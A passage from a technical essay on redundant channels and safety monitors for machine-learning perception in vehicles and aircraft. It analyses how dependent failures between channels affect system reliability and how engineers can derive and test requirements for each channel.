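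The test set had 2,212 computer-generated pictures of 79 runways that were new to the network. The network was wrong on 20% of them, where "wrong" included outlining the runway too inaccurately. Dario and colleagues report results as shares of all pictures. Dividing by the numbers of wrong and right answers shows how well each monitor told them apart:

| Monitor | Share of wrong answers rejected | Share of right answers rejected |
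|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 23% | 20% |
| Appearance of the picture | 20% | 19% |
| Network's internal signals | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected pictures at random would have the same figure in both columns. The position and appearance monitors did hardly better than that, and at this sample size the small differences could be due to chance. The internal monitor was clearly better than chance but missed four-fifths of the errors.

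The monitors complemented each other. Together, the three caught 48% of errors, close to the 51% expected if each had missed errors independently of the others. But their false alarms also added up, and together they needlessly rejected 31% of all pictures. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors are not yet ready for safety-critical use.

A second experiment used the same pictures with added blur, noise, brightness or fog. In heavy fog the appearance monitor rejected 96% of the network's wrong answers, but also 94% of the right ones. In light fog it rejected 37% of the wrong answers and 41% of the right ones. The monitor detected fog but could not predict which foggy pictures the network would get wrong.

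Recognising fog can still be useful if fog is rare and much harder than other conditions. In the vehicle example, fog accounts for 67% of channel A's failures. A monitor that flagged 95% of foggy demands and 1% of the others would cover about 64% of A's failures, if the vehicle could then drive slowly enough to be safe. The remaining failures would mostly happen in conditions that look normal.

In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) argue that unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous and familiar ones are not always safe, so monitors should be judged by how well they detect wrong answers. The landing network illustrates both points. It was still right on about 70% of pictures in heavy fog, and it made many mistakes on pictures that none of the monitors rejected.

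Both kinds of input monitor can share weaknesses with the primary. Fenn and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves trained models. One trained on the primary's training set will treat a kind of picture that was mislabelled in that set as familiar. A monitor for stated conditions avoids this only if somebody has described the conditions completely and the system can measure them. The rules for the landing system required clear weather, for instance, but the position monitor had no weather data, so it could not detect fog.

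Rejecting unusual data can also do harm when the data matter most. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, when an Airbus A300 was rolling violently in a series of stalls. The aircraft really was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, but a monitor treated such rates as implausible and therefore as evidence of a faulty data connection. The resulting automatic reset blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover.

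### Monitors that check the primary's own output

A monitor can also check the primary's output for signs of trouble, such as low confidence or an object that suddenly disappears. Such monitors are cheap because they need no extra sensor. But they share the primary's sensors, data and network, so they can catch only failures that produce such signs.

A backup that monitors the primary network's confidence may miss mistakes the network makes confidently. Suppose a grey patch is vapour in 95 pictures out of 100 and an animal in the other 5. A network whose confidence matches its accuracy would report vapour with 95% confidence every time. A monitor that rejects answers below 80% confidence would accept all 100 answers, including the five that are wrong. Raising the threshold above 95% would make it reject all 100.

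Yang and Wang tested a more elaborate monitor of this kind, the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME). Engineers write a safety rule in a precise mathematical language, and a program turns it into software that checks the rule while the system runs. Their rule covered any object that the network classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead. While the object stayed in that range, the network had to detect it with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of camera frames.

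The monitor ran in a driving simulator, in 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network failed in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In one of the failures it caught, glare from a low sun made the network lose a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor detected that a pedestrian it had been tracking was missing.

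In the two missed failures, the network labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The rule applied only to objects that the network recognised as pedestrians, so mislabelled pedestrians did not violate it. Similar mistakes happen with real equipment. In laboratory tests of the golf cart, the network often labelled a panel with a picture of a car on it as a bed.

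Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. But to enforce this rule, the monitor would have to recognise pedestrians without relying on the network, and recognising pedestrians was the primary's job. The same problem would arise if the network failed to detect a person.

The 94% catch rate probably overstates how good a backup the monitor would be. Yang and Wang defined failure largely by the rule that the monitor checks, which makes a high score likely. One of the 29 failures the monitor caught was a brief drop in confidence while a postbox partly hid a pedestrian. The network never completely lost the pedestrian, and a vehicle might well have braked in time anyway. With only 31 failures in total, the result is also compatible with a true catch rate from 79% to 99%.

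There were no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenarios, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%, or about one in 28 runs. That would be far too many if each false alarm made the vehicle brake hard.

In the landing study, the network was wrong on 82% of pictures with the strongest noise. The internal monitor rejected only 6% of those wrong answers but 46% of the right ones, which is much worse than rejecting pictures at random. A likely reason is that the monitor examined the signals for each runway the network had detected, so it had nothing to examine when the network missed a runway completely.

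### A simple check on another sensor

The lidar brake shares neither the camera nor any learned parts with the primary channel. Its task is also much easier, because it only needs to detect whether something solid is in the way. A network trained on few images of overturned lorries may fail to recognise one, but the lorry still reflects the lidar's laser pulses.

The simplicity of the check also makes it possible to calculate what it will detect. Bansal and colleagues use an earlier result for a standard lidar method that groups nearby laser returns into objects. The method is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

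$$y \geq kx + b$$

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the settings. With invented values of 0.01 for *k* and 0.1 metres for *b*, the lidar is certain to detect an obstacle 50 centimetres high from 40 metres away, but one 30 centimetres high only from 20 metres. The vehicle must be able to stop within that distance, so the smallest obstacle that matters sets a maximum safe speed.

This guarantee depends on the sensor working properly, and fog or a matt black surface can weaken the laser returns it relies on. Average performance is a poor guide to whether the lidar complements the camera well, so the lidar has to be tested on the kinds of demand that the camera fails on.

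A simple check also lacks information that would help it avoid false alarms. Ferreira and colleagues note that a laser signal alone cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle. A car should stop for the pedestrian but may only need to slow down a little for the vehicle. Stopping for everything the laser detects would be safe in theory but would make the car almost unusable.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for confirmation, but this delays the response. Bloomfield and colleagues' golf cart sometimes misjudged the distance of an object that was safely far away. A single such error made it brake, and it then had to stop completely before it could accelerate again. The researchers proposed braking only after several warnings in a row. A car moving at 20 metres per second, with a lidar that scans ten times per second, travels four metres while waiting for two more scans.

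### Simple controllers that take over

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. The capable controller normally runs the system, but the simple one takes over before the capable one can bring the system into a state from which the simple one could not recover.

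This approach does not require anyone to diagnose what is wrong with the primary. In the vehicle, the simple controller brakes if carrying out the primary's next command would make it impossible to stop before the nearest obstacle. It does so whether the command came from a fault or from a reasonable plan that left too little margin.

To answer that question, however, the system needs the location of the nearest obstacle. Ferreira and colleagues observe that traditional safety monitors are often built on the assumption that such information is available. If the camera network supplies it, the safety check will also miss any obstacle the network misses. *Perception Simplex*, an earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on, avoids this by finding obstacles with the simple lidar method. When the learned system misses an obstacle that matters, the safety layer brings the vehicle to a full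 stop.

In 2023, Fenn and colleagues doubted that designs of this kind could easily meet aviation's strictest requirements when the main function is learned. The monitor would have to detect every type of failure correctly in all operating conditions, and it would have to keep working however the learned function failed. They thought separating the two might keep the monitor working, but it was unclear whether anyone could build one that detected failures that reliably.

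The other drawback is excessive caution. Without lane information, the lidar safety layer cannot distinguish a parked car in the vehicle's path from one safely beside it. Bansal and colleagues' Synergistic Simplex design reduces needless stops by passing information both ways between the safety layer and the primary channel.

Passing information from the safety layer to the learned layer is less risky than the reverse. When the safety layer finds an obstacle that the learned layer has missed, it first sends the obstacle's location and requests a new plan. It then checks the new plan in the same way as the old one and brakes if the plan is still unsafe, so the exchange doesn't make an unsafe plan more likely to pass. In a simulation with a planner that could use this information, the vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs without an emergency stop.

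Passing information from the learned layer to the safety layer is harder to justify than the reverse, because the safety layer then depends on a learned component. In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer uses the learned layer's estimate of where the lanes are to set its response to each obstacle. It brakes for obstacles in the vehicle's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in neighbouring lanes and ignores the rest.

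Bansal and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator by replaying commands recorded on an empty road, as if the learned system had missed the obstacle. With the obstacle in its lane, the vehicle crashed in all ten runs using the learned system alone, and in none with either safety layer. With the obstacle beside the lane, there were no crashes, but the vehicle finished only one run in ten with Perception Simplex, compared with seven in ten when the safety layer had lane information.

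They also prove that the original guarantee still holds under certain conditions when the lane estimate is used. The lidar's measurements must be correct, the obstacle must be standing still or moving away, and the vehicle must be slow enough to stop for any obstacle that the lidar is certain to detect. The learned output that the safety layer uses must also be independent of the learned obstacle detector, meaning that neither depends on the other in the diagram of functions. If that output fed the detector, one fault in it could mislead both the detector and the safety layer. The lane estimate must also be correct, because the guarantee covers only cases where nothing but the obstacle detector has failed.

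This definition of independence is weak because it allows a common cause. Lane detection and obstacle detection count as independent even if both use the same camera, because there is no arrow from one to the other. In the experiment, a single learned model calculated both from the same camera and lidar data, so a low sun could hide an obstacle and distort the lane markings at the same time. The proof does not cover that case, because it assumes the lanes are detected correctly. The learned model and the safety layer also both used lidar data, so the assumption that the sensors work properly excludes lidar faults, another possible common cause.

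Bansal and colleagues do calculate what happens when both the lane estimate and the obstacle detector are wrong. Let *f*₁ be the chance that the wrong lanes alone make the system fail, *f*₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does so when nothing corrects it, and *f*₃ the chance that the wrong lanes mislead the safety layer. Then

| Design | Chance of failure when both are wrong | If *f*₁ = 10%, *f*₂ = 100%, *f*₃ = 50% |
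|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 100% |
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 55% |

The percentages are invented, but they show that the increase in risk need not be small. Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal and argue that a vehicle with wrong lane information is unsafe anyway. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often both estimates are wrong together, which their experiments did not measure. An engineer could measure this by collecting cases in which the obstacle detector fails and checking how often the lane estimate is also wrong.

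### Making the choice

The choice of backup should start from the demands on which the primary fails. In the fog example, two backups with the same pfd gave very different system pfds. A list of the primary's known failures, grouped by condition and type of obstacle, is therefore more useful for comparing backups than their overall pfds.

A simple check that uses a different sensor is usually the best backup to try first for missed obstacles. It shares the least with the primary channel, and engineers can often work out which obstacles it will detect. Its main drawback is needless braking, which is easier to tolerate at low speed or on a closed site than on a motorway. If neither sensor works in fog, the system also needs one that does, or a rule that limits speed in fog.

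A Simplex design suits systems that can easily reach a safe state. A delivery robot can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its simple controller must do much more and is harder to verify. An input monitor is worth adding when a rare and recognisable condition causes a large share of the failures and the system has a safe way to respond. Monitors of the primary's own output can catch unstable detections with little overhead, but they miss confident errors, so they are weak as the only defence.

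A second network makes most sense when the backup has to recognise things that no simple rule can. Its developers should make it as different from the primary as they can, starting with the sensor and the sources of the training pictures and labels. Changing the random initialisation or network design helps much less.

Several signs suggest that a supposedly diverse backup is not diverse:

- The backup fails much more often on demands that the primary failed on than on other demands.
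- A monitor rejects about the same share of right answers as of wrong ones, so its alarms have little to do with the primary's failures.
- Covering the camera or feeding the primary false data changes what the backup does, although the diagram shows no connection between them.
- Some combination of status signals makes the system ignore a backup that is working, as happened on the A340.
- The safety argument assumes that some other learned output is correct in the same conditions that make the primary fail.
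- The backup scores well only on failures that its own rule defines, and nobody has tested it on failures that people identified in another way.

Engineers can do these checks early, while the backup is still easy to change, because none of them requires a precise estimate of the system pfd. The checks need to be repeated whenever the primary is retrained, because it may then fail on different demands.

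## Deriving each channel's requirement from the system target

Once engineers have chosen a backup, the teams building the two channels each need a limit on how often their channel may fail. The formulas given so far calculate the system pfd from how often each channel fails on each kind of demand. Working back from a target pfd has no single answer, because many pairs of channels would meet it. How strict the limits must be depends largely on how much the engineers know about which failures coincide.

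The vehicle's target is a system pfd of 1 in 100,000, or 10 in a million. Its channels fail on 0.299% and 0.199% of demands, and because both do badly in fog, they fail together on about 200 demands in a million. Engineers would not have such exact figures in practice, but the example includes them to show how far each method's answer is from the truth.

### Requirements without any knowledge of dependence

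Two channels cannot fail together more often than either of them fails alone, so

$$\text{pfd}_{\text{system}} \leq \min(\text{pfd}_A, \text{pfd}_B)$$

They reach this limit if the other channel fails on every demand where the better one fails. Engineers who know both averages but nothing about dependence can therefore count only on the better channel. For the vehicle, that is B, so the guaranteed figure is about 2 in 1,000, or 200 times the target.

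To guarantee the target on this basis, one channel alone must fail on no more than 1 demand in 100,000. B would need to fail 200 times less often than it does now, or A 300 times less often. Improving both channels to a lesser standard is not enough. If each failed on 1 demand in 50,000, the system would miss the target only if more than half of each channel's failures coincided, but nobody can rule that out without evidence about the overlap. The weaker channel has no requirement, since the guaranteed figure would be the same without it.

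### Requirements on coinciding failures

The limits become much looser if the engineers can find out how often B fails on the demands that A gets wrong. The system pfd is A's pfd multiplied by that probability, so the target is met when

$$P(\text{B fails} \mid \text{A fails}) \leq \frac{\text{target}}{\text{pfd}_A} = \frac{0.00001}{0.00299} \approx 0.0033$$

B may miss at most 1 in 300 of A's failures, so its coverage must be at least 99.67%. Its actual coverage is 93.3%, which means it misses about 1 in 15, or about 20 times the limit.

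This shortfall could easily be missed in B's overall record. B succeeds on 99.8% of all demands, but nearly all of those successes are on demands that A also handles, where the vehicle does not need B. The 99.8% therefore does not show that B meets the 99.67% requirement, which applies only to demands where A fails. In a million demands, A fails on 2,990 and B on 1,990, and B's record does not show how many of these failures overlap. B's coverage could be anywhere from 33%, if all of its failures are among A's, to 100%, if none are. The target allows 10 shared failures, and the true number is 201.

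The requirement must therefore specify which demands it applies to, and checking it takes a collection of A's failures. It also holds for only one version of A. In the earlier example where more training data helped A only on easy demands, the limit on B loosens from 0.33% to 0.48% of A's failures, but the share that B misses rises from 6.7% to 9.5%, which is still about twenty times the limit.

Dependence can also be expressed as a correlation, which is 0 if the channels fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, show that for two channels with the same small pfd *p* and correlation ρ,

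$$\text{pfd}_{\text{system}} \approx \rho p + p^2$$

Solving this for *p* gives the limit on each channel. For the vehicle's target the limits are:

| Correlation between failures | Limit on each channel's pfd |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 316 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,090 |
| 0.08 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 |

Correlations that would be negligible in most fields matter here, because the first term outweighs the second as soon as ρ is larger than *p*. The vehicle's two channels have a correlation of 0.08, but with their present pfds the target allows only 0.0017. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that with a correlation of 0.01, a pair can be at most about 100 times better than one of its channels. With the same correlation, Weast's two proposed sensing subsystems would go about a million hours between joint failures, a tenth of the stated goal, instead of 100 million.

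Gottschalk and colleagues also measured the correlation between pairs of neural networks trained to classify small images. On handwritten letters, it was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same data and 0.58 when each had its own. On small colour photographs, separate data reduced it from about 0.74 to 0.65. Using different network designs or starting weights barely changed the correlation. At a correlation of 0.6, each network would have to nearly meet the system target on its own, even with the other as a backup. These were simple networks that got between 9% and 34% of images wrong, and the correlation might be different for channels that fail on 1 demand in 300.

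A third way to describe dependence is as a ratio. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* relaxes independence to the condition that two subsystems fail together at most *c* times as often as independent ones would. The vehicle's *c* is 34. If it stayed there, two equal channels would each need a pfd of about 1 in 1,840, compared with 1 in 8,000 under the correlation of 0.08.

The two figures come from the same pair of channels but differ because each calculation holds a different quantity constant as the channels improve. The ratio stays the same if both channels improve by the same factor on every demand, foggy or clear. The correlation stays roughly the same if hard demands become rarer but are just as hard when they occur. If the teams improve their channels only on easy demands, neither figure is right. No limit on the averages is then strict enough, because fog alone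 causes 200 joint failures in a million demands. A team cannot tell from a single number for dependence which demands its channel needs to handle better.

### A budget for each class of demand

Engineers who know how often both channels fail in each demand class can set requirements class by class. If class *i* makes up a share *f* of demands, and A and B fail on shares *a* and *b* of it, the pair meets the target when

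$$\sum_i f_i\,a_i\,b_i \leq \text{target}$$

Easy demands use up 1 of the 10 joint failures that the target allows in a million demands. That leaves 9 for fog, which currently causes 200, so the contribution from fog has to fall by a factor of 22. Any of the following changes would do this if everything else stayed the same:

| Change | Now | Required |
|---|---|---|
| B fails less often in fog | 10% | 0.45% |
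| A fails less often in fog | 20% | 0.9% |
| Both fail less often in fog | A 20%, B 10% | A 4.2%, B 2.1% |
| Fewer demands arise in fog | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,200 |

Dividing the improvement between the two channels may well take the least effort of the technical options. Because their failure rates are multiplied together, each channel needs to improve by a factor of only 4.7.

Improving B on easy demands barely helps the system. If B never failed on them, its pfd would fall by about half, from 0.199% to 0.1%, but the system pfd would fall only from 201 to 200 in a million. A team that has to meet an average pfd may still choose this work, because easy demands are plentiful and the causes of B's failures on them may be simpler to fix.

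The last row of the table leaves both channels unchanged and restricts where the vehicle operates. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists such restrictions among the remedies in ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle function works as designed but not well enough. To meet the target, the vehicle would need to avoid more than 95% of its foggy demands, including those where fog forms during a journey. A fog monitor that detected exactly 95% of them and made those demands safe would leave the system pfd at 11 in a million, just over the target.

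Defining the classes takes care, because both channels' failure rates may vary within a class. The earlier example divided fog into equal shares of light and dense, where A fails on 5% and 35% of demands respectively. Suppose B's team reports an average failure rate of 0.45% in fog, as required, but B never fails in light fog and fails on 0.9% of demands in dense fog. The system pfd is then 17 in a million, although both channels meet their limits.

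The specification can prevent this by making B's limit a ceiling for every kind of foggy demand. If B fails on no more than 0.45% of each kind, it does not matter how A's failures are spread across the fog, and A's limit can remain an average. Similarly, when there are too many classes to handle, Bishop and colleagues merge some of them and use the highest failure probability among those merged.

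The specification should also state how common each class of demand may be. If the vehicle moves to a city where 2% of demands arise in fog, a pair that only just met its target will have a system pfd of 19 in a million, even though neither channel has changed.

### The bin-filling bound

A class-by-class budget requires A's failure rate in every class, but for a complex channel this is hard to obtain, and often only an overall figure exists. The backup is simpler, so more detail may be available for it. Bishop and colleagues worked out what engineers can guarantee in this situation. It is one of the special cases that Zhao and colleagues suggested as a possible route to channel requirements.

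Their system is the protection system of a nuclear reactor. One channel contains software as well as hardware, and the other contains only hardware. In the case that prompted the work, the engineers had fewer than 20 demand classes, defined by which equipment had to work for the channels to respond. They could estimate how often the hardware would fail in each class, but for the software they had only one average. The method assumes that the software's failures fall in the worst possible places:

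1. List the demand classes in order of the backup's failure probability, with the highest first.
2. Treat the software's overall pfd as an amount to distribute. Give the first class just enough to make the primary fail on every demand in it.
3. Do the same for the next class, and continue until the amount runs out. The last class to receive any may get only part of what it could hold, and the classes after it get none.
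4. For each class, multiply its share of demands by the two channels' failure probabilities, and add up the results.

Bishop and colleagues call this bin-filling, with the classes as the bins. Let *h(i)* be the chance that the primary's hardware fails in class *i*, *f(i)* the class's share of demands, and *S(i)* the amount still to distribute. The software failure probability for the class is then

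$$s(i) = \min\left(1 - h(i),\ \frac{S(i)}{f(i)}\right), \qquad S(i+1) = S(i) - f(i)\,s(i)$$

This gives the worst case because any other arrangement can be made worse by moving some of the software's failure probability from a class where the backup rarely fails to one where it fails more often. The software's average stays the same, but the two channels fail together more often. Once the worst classes are full, no such move can increase joint failures further. The method also assumes that the primary's hardware and software never fail on the same demand, which makes the primary's total failure probability as high as it can be.

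Bishop and colleagues give an artificial example with six classes and a software pfd of 1 in 1,000. The last column here multiplies out their figures:

| Share of demands | Backup fails | Primary's hardware fails | Primary's software fails (worst case) | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0.090 |
| 0.009% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.720 |
| 0.09% | 0.7% | 0.04% | 99.96% | 6.300 |
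| 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.01% | 0.167 |
| 9% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0 | 0.009 |
| 90% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0 | 0.036 |

The bound on the system pfd is 7.32 in a million. Applying the software's average of 1 in 1,000 to every class would give 0.68 in a million, about eleven times lower. Most of the bound comes from the third class, which contains fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The better channel alone would give a bound of 466 in a million, so knowing the backup's failure rates by class lowers the bound by a factor of 64.

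The gap between the bound and the simple calculation depends on how much the backup's failure rate varies between classes. In a second example, where that rate ranges only from 0.5% to 0.9%, the bound is 28.8 in a million and the simple calculation gives 24.8 in a million. If the backup failed equally often in every class, the two results would be the same.

For the vehicle, B's worst class is fog, which makes up 1% of demands. A's pfd of 0.299% is less than that, so in the worst case all of A's failures occur in fog, where A fails on 29.9% of demands. B fails on 10% of foggy demands, which gives a system pfd of 3.0 in 10,000. Whenever A's pfd is smaller than the share of demands in B's worst class, the bound is A's pfd multiplied by B's highest failure rate.

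To meet the system target with B unchanged, A would need a pfd of 1 in 10,000, about 30 times lower than now. With A unchanged, B could fail on no more than 0.33% of demands in any class. B's team can work to this limit without knowing where A fails, but it is a little stricter than the 0.45% in fog that a full class-by-class budget allows.

Not knowing A's weak points matters more if the vehicle is to meet its target by avoiding fog. Foggy demands would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 demands instead of 1 in 2,200, because A might fail on every remaining foggy demand.

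### Using the bound with a learned primary

The calculation uses no information about the software except its overall pfd, so a neural network can take the software's place if its pfd is per whole demand, such as an encounter with an obstacle, and is based on the same demand profile as the class shares. A fault in the network must also not be able to disable the backup. Anything that can disable both channels needs its own class, with a high failure probability for each channel.

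Retraining a learned channel may move its failures from one kind of demand to another, but the bound already assumes the worst-case distribution of failures across demands. It therefore remains valid as long as the new network's overall pfd is no higher and the backup and demand profile have not changed.

The condition on the backup is harder to meet. Its failure probability must be the same for every demand in a class, or the primary's failures could be concentrated on the demands in that class where the backup is most likely to fail. Bishop and colleagues could defend this condition for reactor hardware, which fails mainly because a part such as a valve or pump breaks down. The probability of a breakdown depends on which parts the demand uses and hardly at all on the exact temperature or pressure in the reactor.

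The lidar brake can fail because of what is in the road, not only because a part breaks. Suppose its 0.1% failure rate on easy demands comes entirely from matt black obstacles, which it always misses. The class average is still correct, but the bound does not hold, because A's failures could include every one of those obstacles, with the rest of A's failures in fog. The system pfd would then be 1.2 in 1,000, four times the supposed worst case.

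Engineers can fix this by defining the classes by whatever determines B's success, such as an obstacle's height, distance and reflectivity. Where they can calculate that the lidar will detect an obstacle, B fails only through equipment faults, and a constant failure rate is plausible. Demands that the calculation doesn't cover should go into a class where B's assumed failure rate is 100%. That class can account for most of the bound. If it contains 1 demand in 1,000, the bound is at least 1 in 1,000. For the vehicle to meet its target, the class would have to contain fewer than 1 demand in 100,000, unless the engineers also know something about how A performs there.

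Bishop and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable for a backup with complex logic that might contain design faults affecting particular demands, even if the logic is hard-wired. They recommend a more conservative method designed for two software channels.

This method is even less suitable when the backup is a second neural network. Gottschalk and colleagues tried to group images by difficulty so that two networks would fail independently within each group. They sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were, but failures remained dependent in every group. The correlation was between 0.23 and 0.45 for the images with the most uncertainty and close to 1 for those with the least. A network's own confidence is therefore not a safe basis for defining demand classes.

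### Comparing the answers

The vehicle's system pfd looks very different depending on the method:

| Method | What the engineers must know | System pfd | Limit on B if A stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the averages | Both averages, and that failures are independent | 0.000006 | 0.33% averaged over all demands |
| Class by class (true value) | Both channels' failure rates in each class | 0.0002 | 0.45% in fog |
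| Bin-filling | A's average and B's failure rate in each class | 0.0003 | 0.33% in every class |
| Better channel alone | Both averages | 0.002 | 0.001% averaged over all demands |

Multiplying the two channels' pfds gives the only result that meets the target of 0.00001, and it is the only wrong result. The product rule and bin-filling both give a limit of 0.33% for B, which is the target divided by A's pfd. This is also the highest rate at which B may fail on the demands that defeat A. B's average pfd over all demands is 0.199%, already within the limit, but that shows the system meets the target only if the channels fail independently. If B stays within the limit in every class of demand, the system meets the target wherever A's failures fall. A specification that gives only the 0.33% figure omits the most important part, which is whether the limit applies to the average or to every class.

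Bin-filling comes close to the true value here because most of A's failures are in fog, where B is weakest. It would be much too pessimistic for a well-chosen backup. If B's hard demands involved matt black obstacles instead of fog, the true system pfd would be 4 in a million, but the bound would still be 300 in a million because it covers the case where all of A's failures are on matt black obstacles. To get credit for a backup that fails on different demands, engineers need at least rough failure rates for A in the classes where B is weak. Bishop and colleagues similarly say that, for software, an estimate for each class is far better than one for all demands together.

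### How recent work derives requirements for learned components

Several recent methods derive a neural network's requirement from the system target. They differ most in their assumptions about failures that might coincide.

Dong and colleagues start with a structured search for hazards, link each hazard to its causes as a chain of events, and combine the chains into a fault tree. For an underwater inspection robot, one chain leads from a misclassified object to the loss of a safe distance from a pipeline or cable. Engineers then set a tolerable probability for the event at the top of the tree and try different probabilities for the events at the bottom until the calculated top-event probability is within that limit. The network may need several rounds of retraining to meet its assigned failure probability. The procedure has no step for estimating the dependence between redundant channels,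 so engineers would have to add the conditional probability that one channel fails given that the other has failed.

*The missing link* (2021) limits the probability that one perception component's mistakes lead to a crash, assuming that all other components work as designed. For a channel with a backup, this assumption needs to be stated more precisely, because a lidar in fog can work as designed and still miss the obstacle. The method lets engineers replace the assumption with a failure rate. For the vehicle, the right rate would be 6.7%, the share of A's failures that B also misses. Using B's overall rate of 0.2% would again multiply the two channels' average failure rates.

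Dependence also matters within a single channel that sees the same object many times. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives requirements for a network that detects No Entry signs while an aircraft is taxiing. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in no more than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. The network examines 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. If the images are independent, a network that misses the sign in 10% of images will fail to confirm it 5 times in 100,000, so Pai sets the limit at 10% per image.

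Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign are not independent. Suppose that 1% of signs are faded and the network misses them in 80% of images, while it misses other signs in 9.3%. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the system fails to confirm about 1 sign in 100, roughly 50 times the original limit of 2 in 10,000. Pai argues that the independence assumption only helps to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify them with real, dependent image sequences. This is sound as long as they also verify the original limit. The limit per image is then a design goal that might turn out to be far too loose.

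*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) treats repeated observations in the opposite way. The target in its example is less than one collision in 100,000 kilometres. If a car meets fewer than one stationary obstacle per 100 kilometres, its braking function may fail on at most 1 in 1,000 of them. The car estimates its distance to an obstacle several times as it approaches, and the analysis assumes the worst case, in which all the estimates are dangerously wrong whenever the best one is. This is the better-channel bound applied to successive observations by one channel. If the network in Pai's example likewise missed a sign in either all 12 images or none, its limit per image would be 2 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10. The true requirement lies between these two limits, and finding it requires data on whole encounters.

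Mobileye, the self-driving developer, describes a design with three parts. A primary predicts where the lane is, a guardian checks the prediction, and a fallback takes over if the guardian rejects it. The system fails only if at least two of the three parts fail, so if each fails with a probability of at most ε and the failures are independent, the system's failure probability is of the order of ε². With ε at 1 in 1,000, that probability is at most about 3 in a million. If failures in each pair of parts instead had a correlation of 0.08, as in the example vehicle's channels, it could be as high as 240 in a million. The design therefore needs a limit on how often each pair fails together.

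According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 lets manufacturers derive a separate target for each redundant channel if they analyse whether the channels are independent and account for any dependence in their statistics. They cite work by Berk and colleagues, which derives requirements for individual sensors from a requirement on the whole perception system and compares two models. The binomial model treats sensor errors as independent, while the beta-binomial model lets the failure probability vary from one occasion to the next but gives all the sensors the same probability each time. The beta-binomial model is Eckhardt and Lee's model with a beta distribution for the variation in difficulty. For two sensors, it leads to the correlation formula above, which still requires a value for the correlation.

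Betschinske and colleagues rate this approach well for producing a number, but they warn that it is only as good as the analysis of dependence, which requires knowledge of the system's internal design that an outside tester may not have. They also doubt that the approach can often apply to a whole function, because they consider a fully independent second channel for something as complex as automatic emergency braking "typically neither economically feasible nor desirable". In most cases, then, manufacturers could split the target only for parts of the function.

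## Testing the pair together, and again after retraining

Separate tests of two channels show how often each one fails, but not how often they fail on the same demand. To measure that, engineers have to run both channels on the same demands and compare the results.

### Recording all four outcomes

In a paired test, engineers record for each demand whether A succeeded and whether B succeeded. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, call this a "clear box" view. A "black box" view records only whether the system as a whole succeeded. On a million random demands, the vehicle's channels would produce roughly these counts:

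| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 995,221 | 1,789 | 997,010 |
| A fails | 2,789 | 201 | 2,990 |
| Total | 998,010 | 1,990 | 1,000,000 |

If A fails on *n*_A of *N* demands, B on *n*_B, and both on *n*_AB, the estimates are

$$\text{pfd}_{\text{system}} = \frac{n_{AB}}{N}, \qquad \text{coverage} = 1 - \frac{n_{AB}}{n_A}, \qquad \text{ratio to the product} = \frac{n_{AB}\,N}{n_A\,n_B}$$

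With these counts, the formulas give the same figures for the vehicle as before: a system pfd of 201 in a million, coverage of 93.3% and a ratio of 34.

Filling in the table is harder in road tests than in theory, because when A brakes early, the obstacle may never come close enough for B to react. Engineers then have to work out from the lidar recording whether B would have braked in time.

Joint failures are the hardest to count because neither channel detects the obstacle, so a log of the channels' own detections leaves them out. The usual way to estimate the missing count from the other three counts assumes that the channels fail independently, and here it would give 5 joint failures instead of 201. Engineers need another record of what was in the road, such as one made by people reviewing the recordings.

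### Why a small correlation can hide strong dependence

Statistical software often summarises a table like this with the correlation coefficient,

$$\rho = \frac{P_{AB} - P_A P_B}{\sqrt{P_A(1-P_A)\,P_B(1-P_B)}}$$

where *P*_A and *P*_B are the channels' pfds and *P*_AB is the system pfd. For the vehicle it is only 0.08. Anyone who took that to mean "almost independent" would underestimate the system pfd by a factor of 34.

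The same correlation also means very different things at different failure rates. This is what 0.08 implies for two equally reliable channels:

| Each channel's pfd | Joint failures compared with independent channels |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.7 times as many |
| 1 in 100 | 9 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 81 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800 times |

A correlation measured on a difficult test set, where both channels fail often, therefore cannot simply be carried over to ordinary driving.

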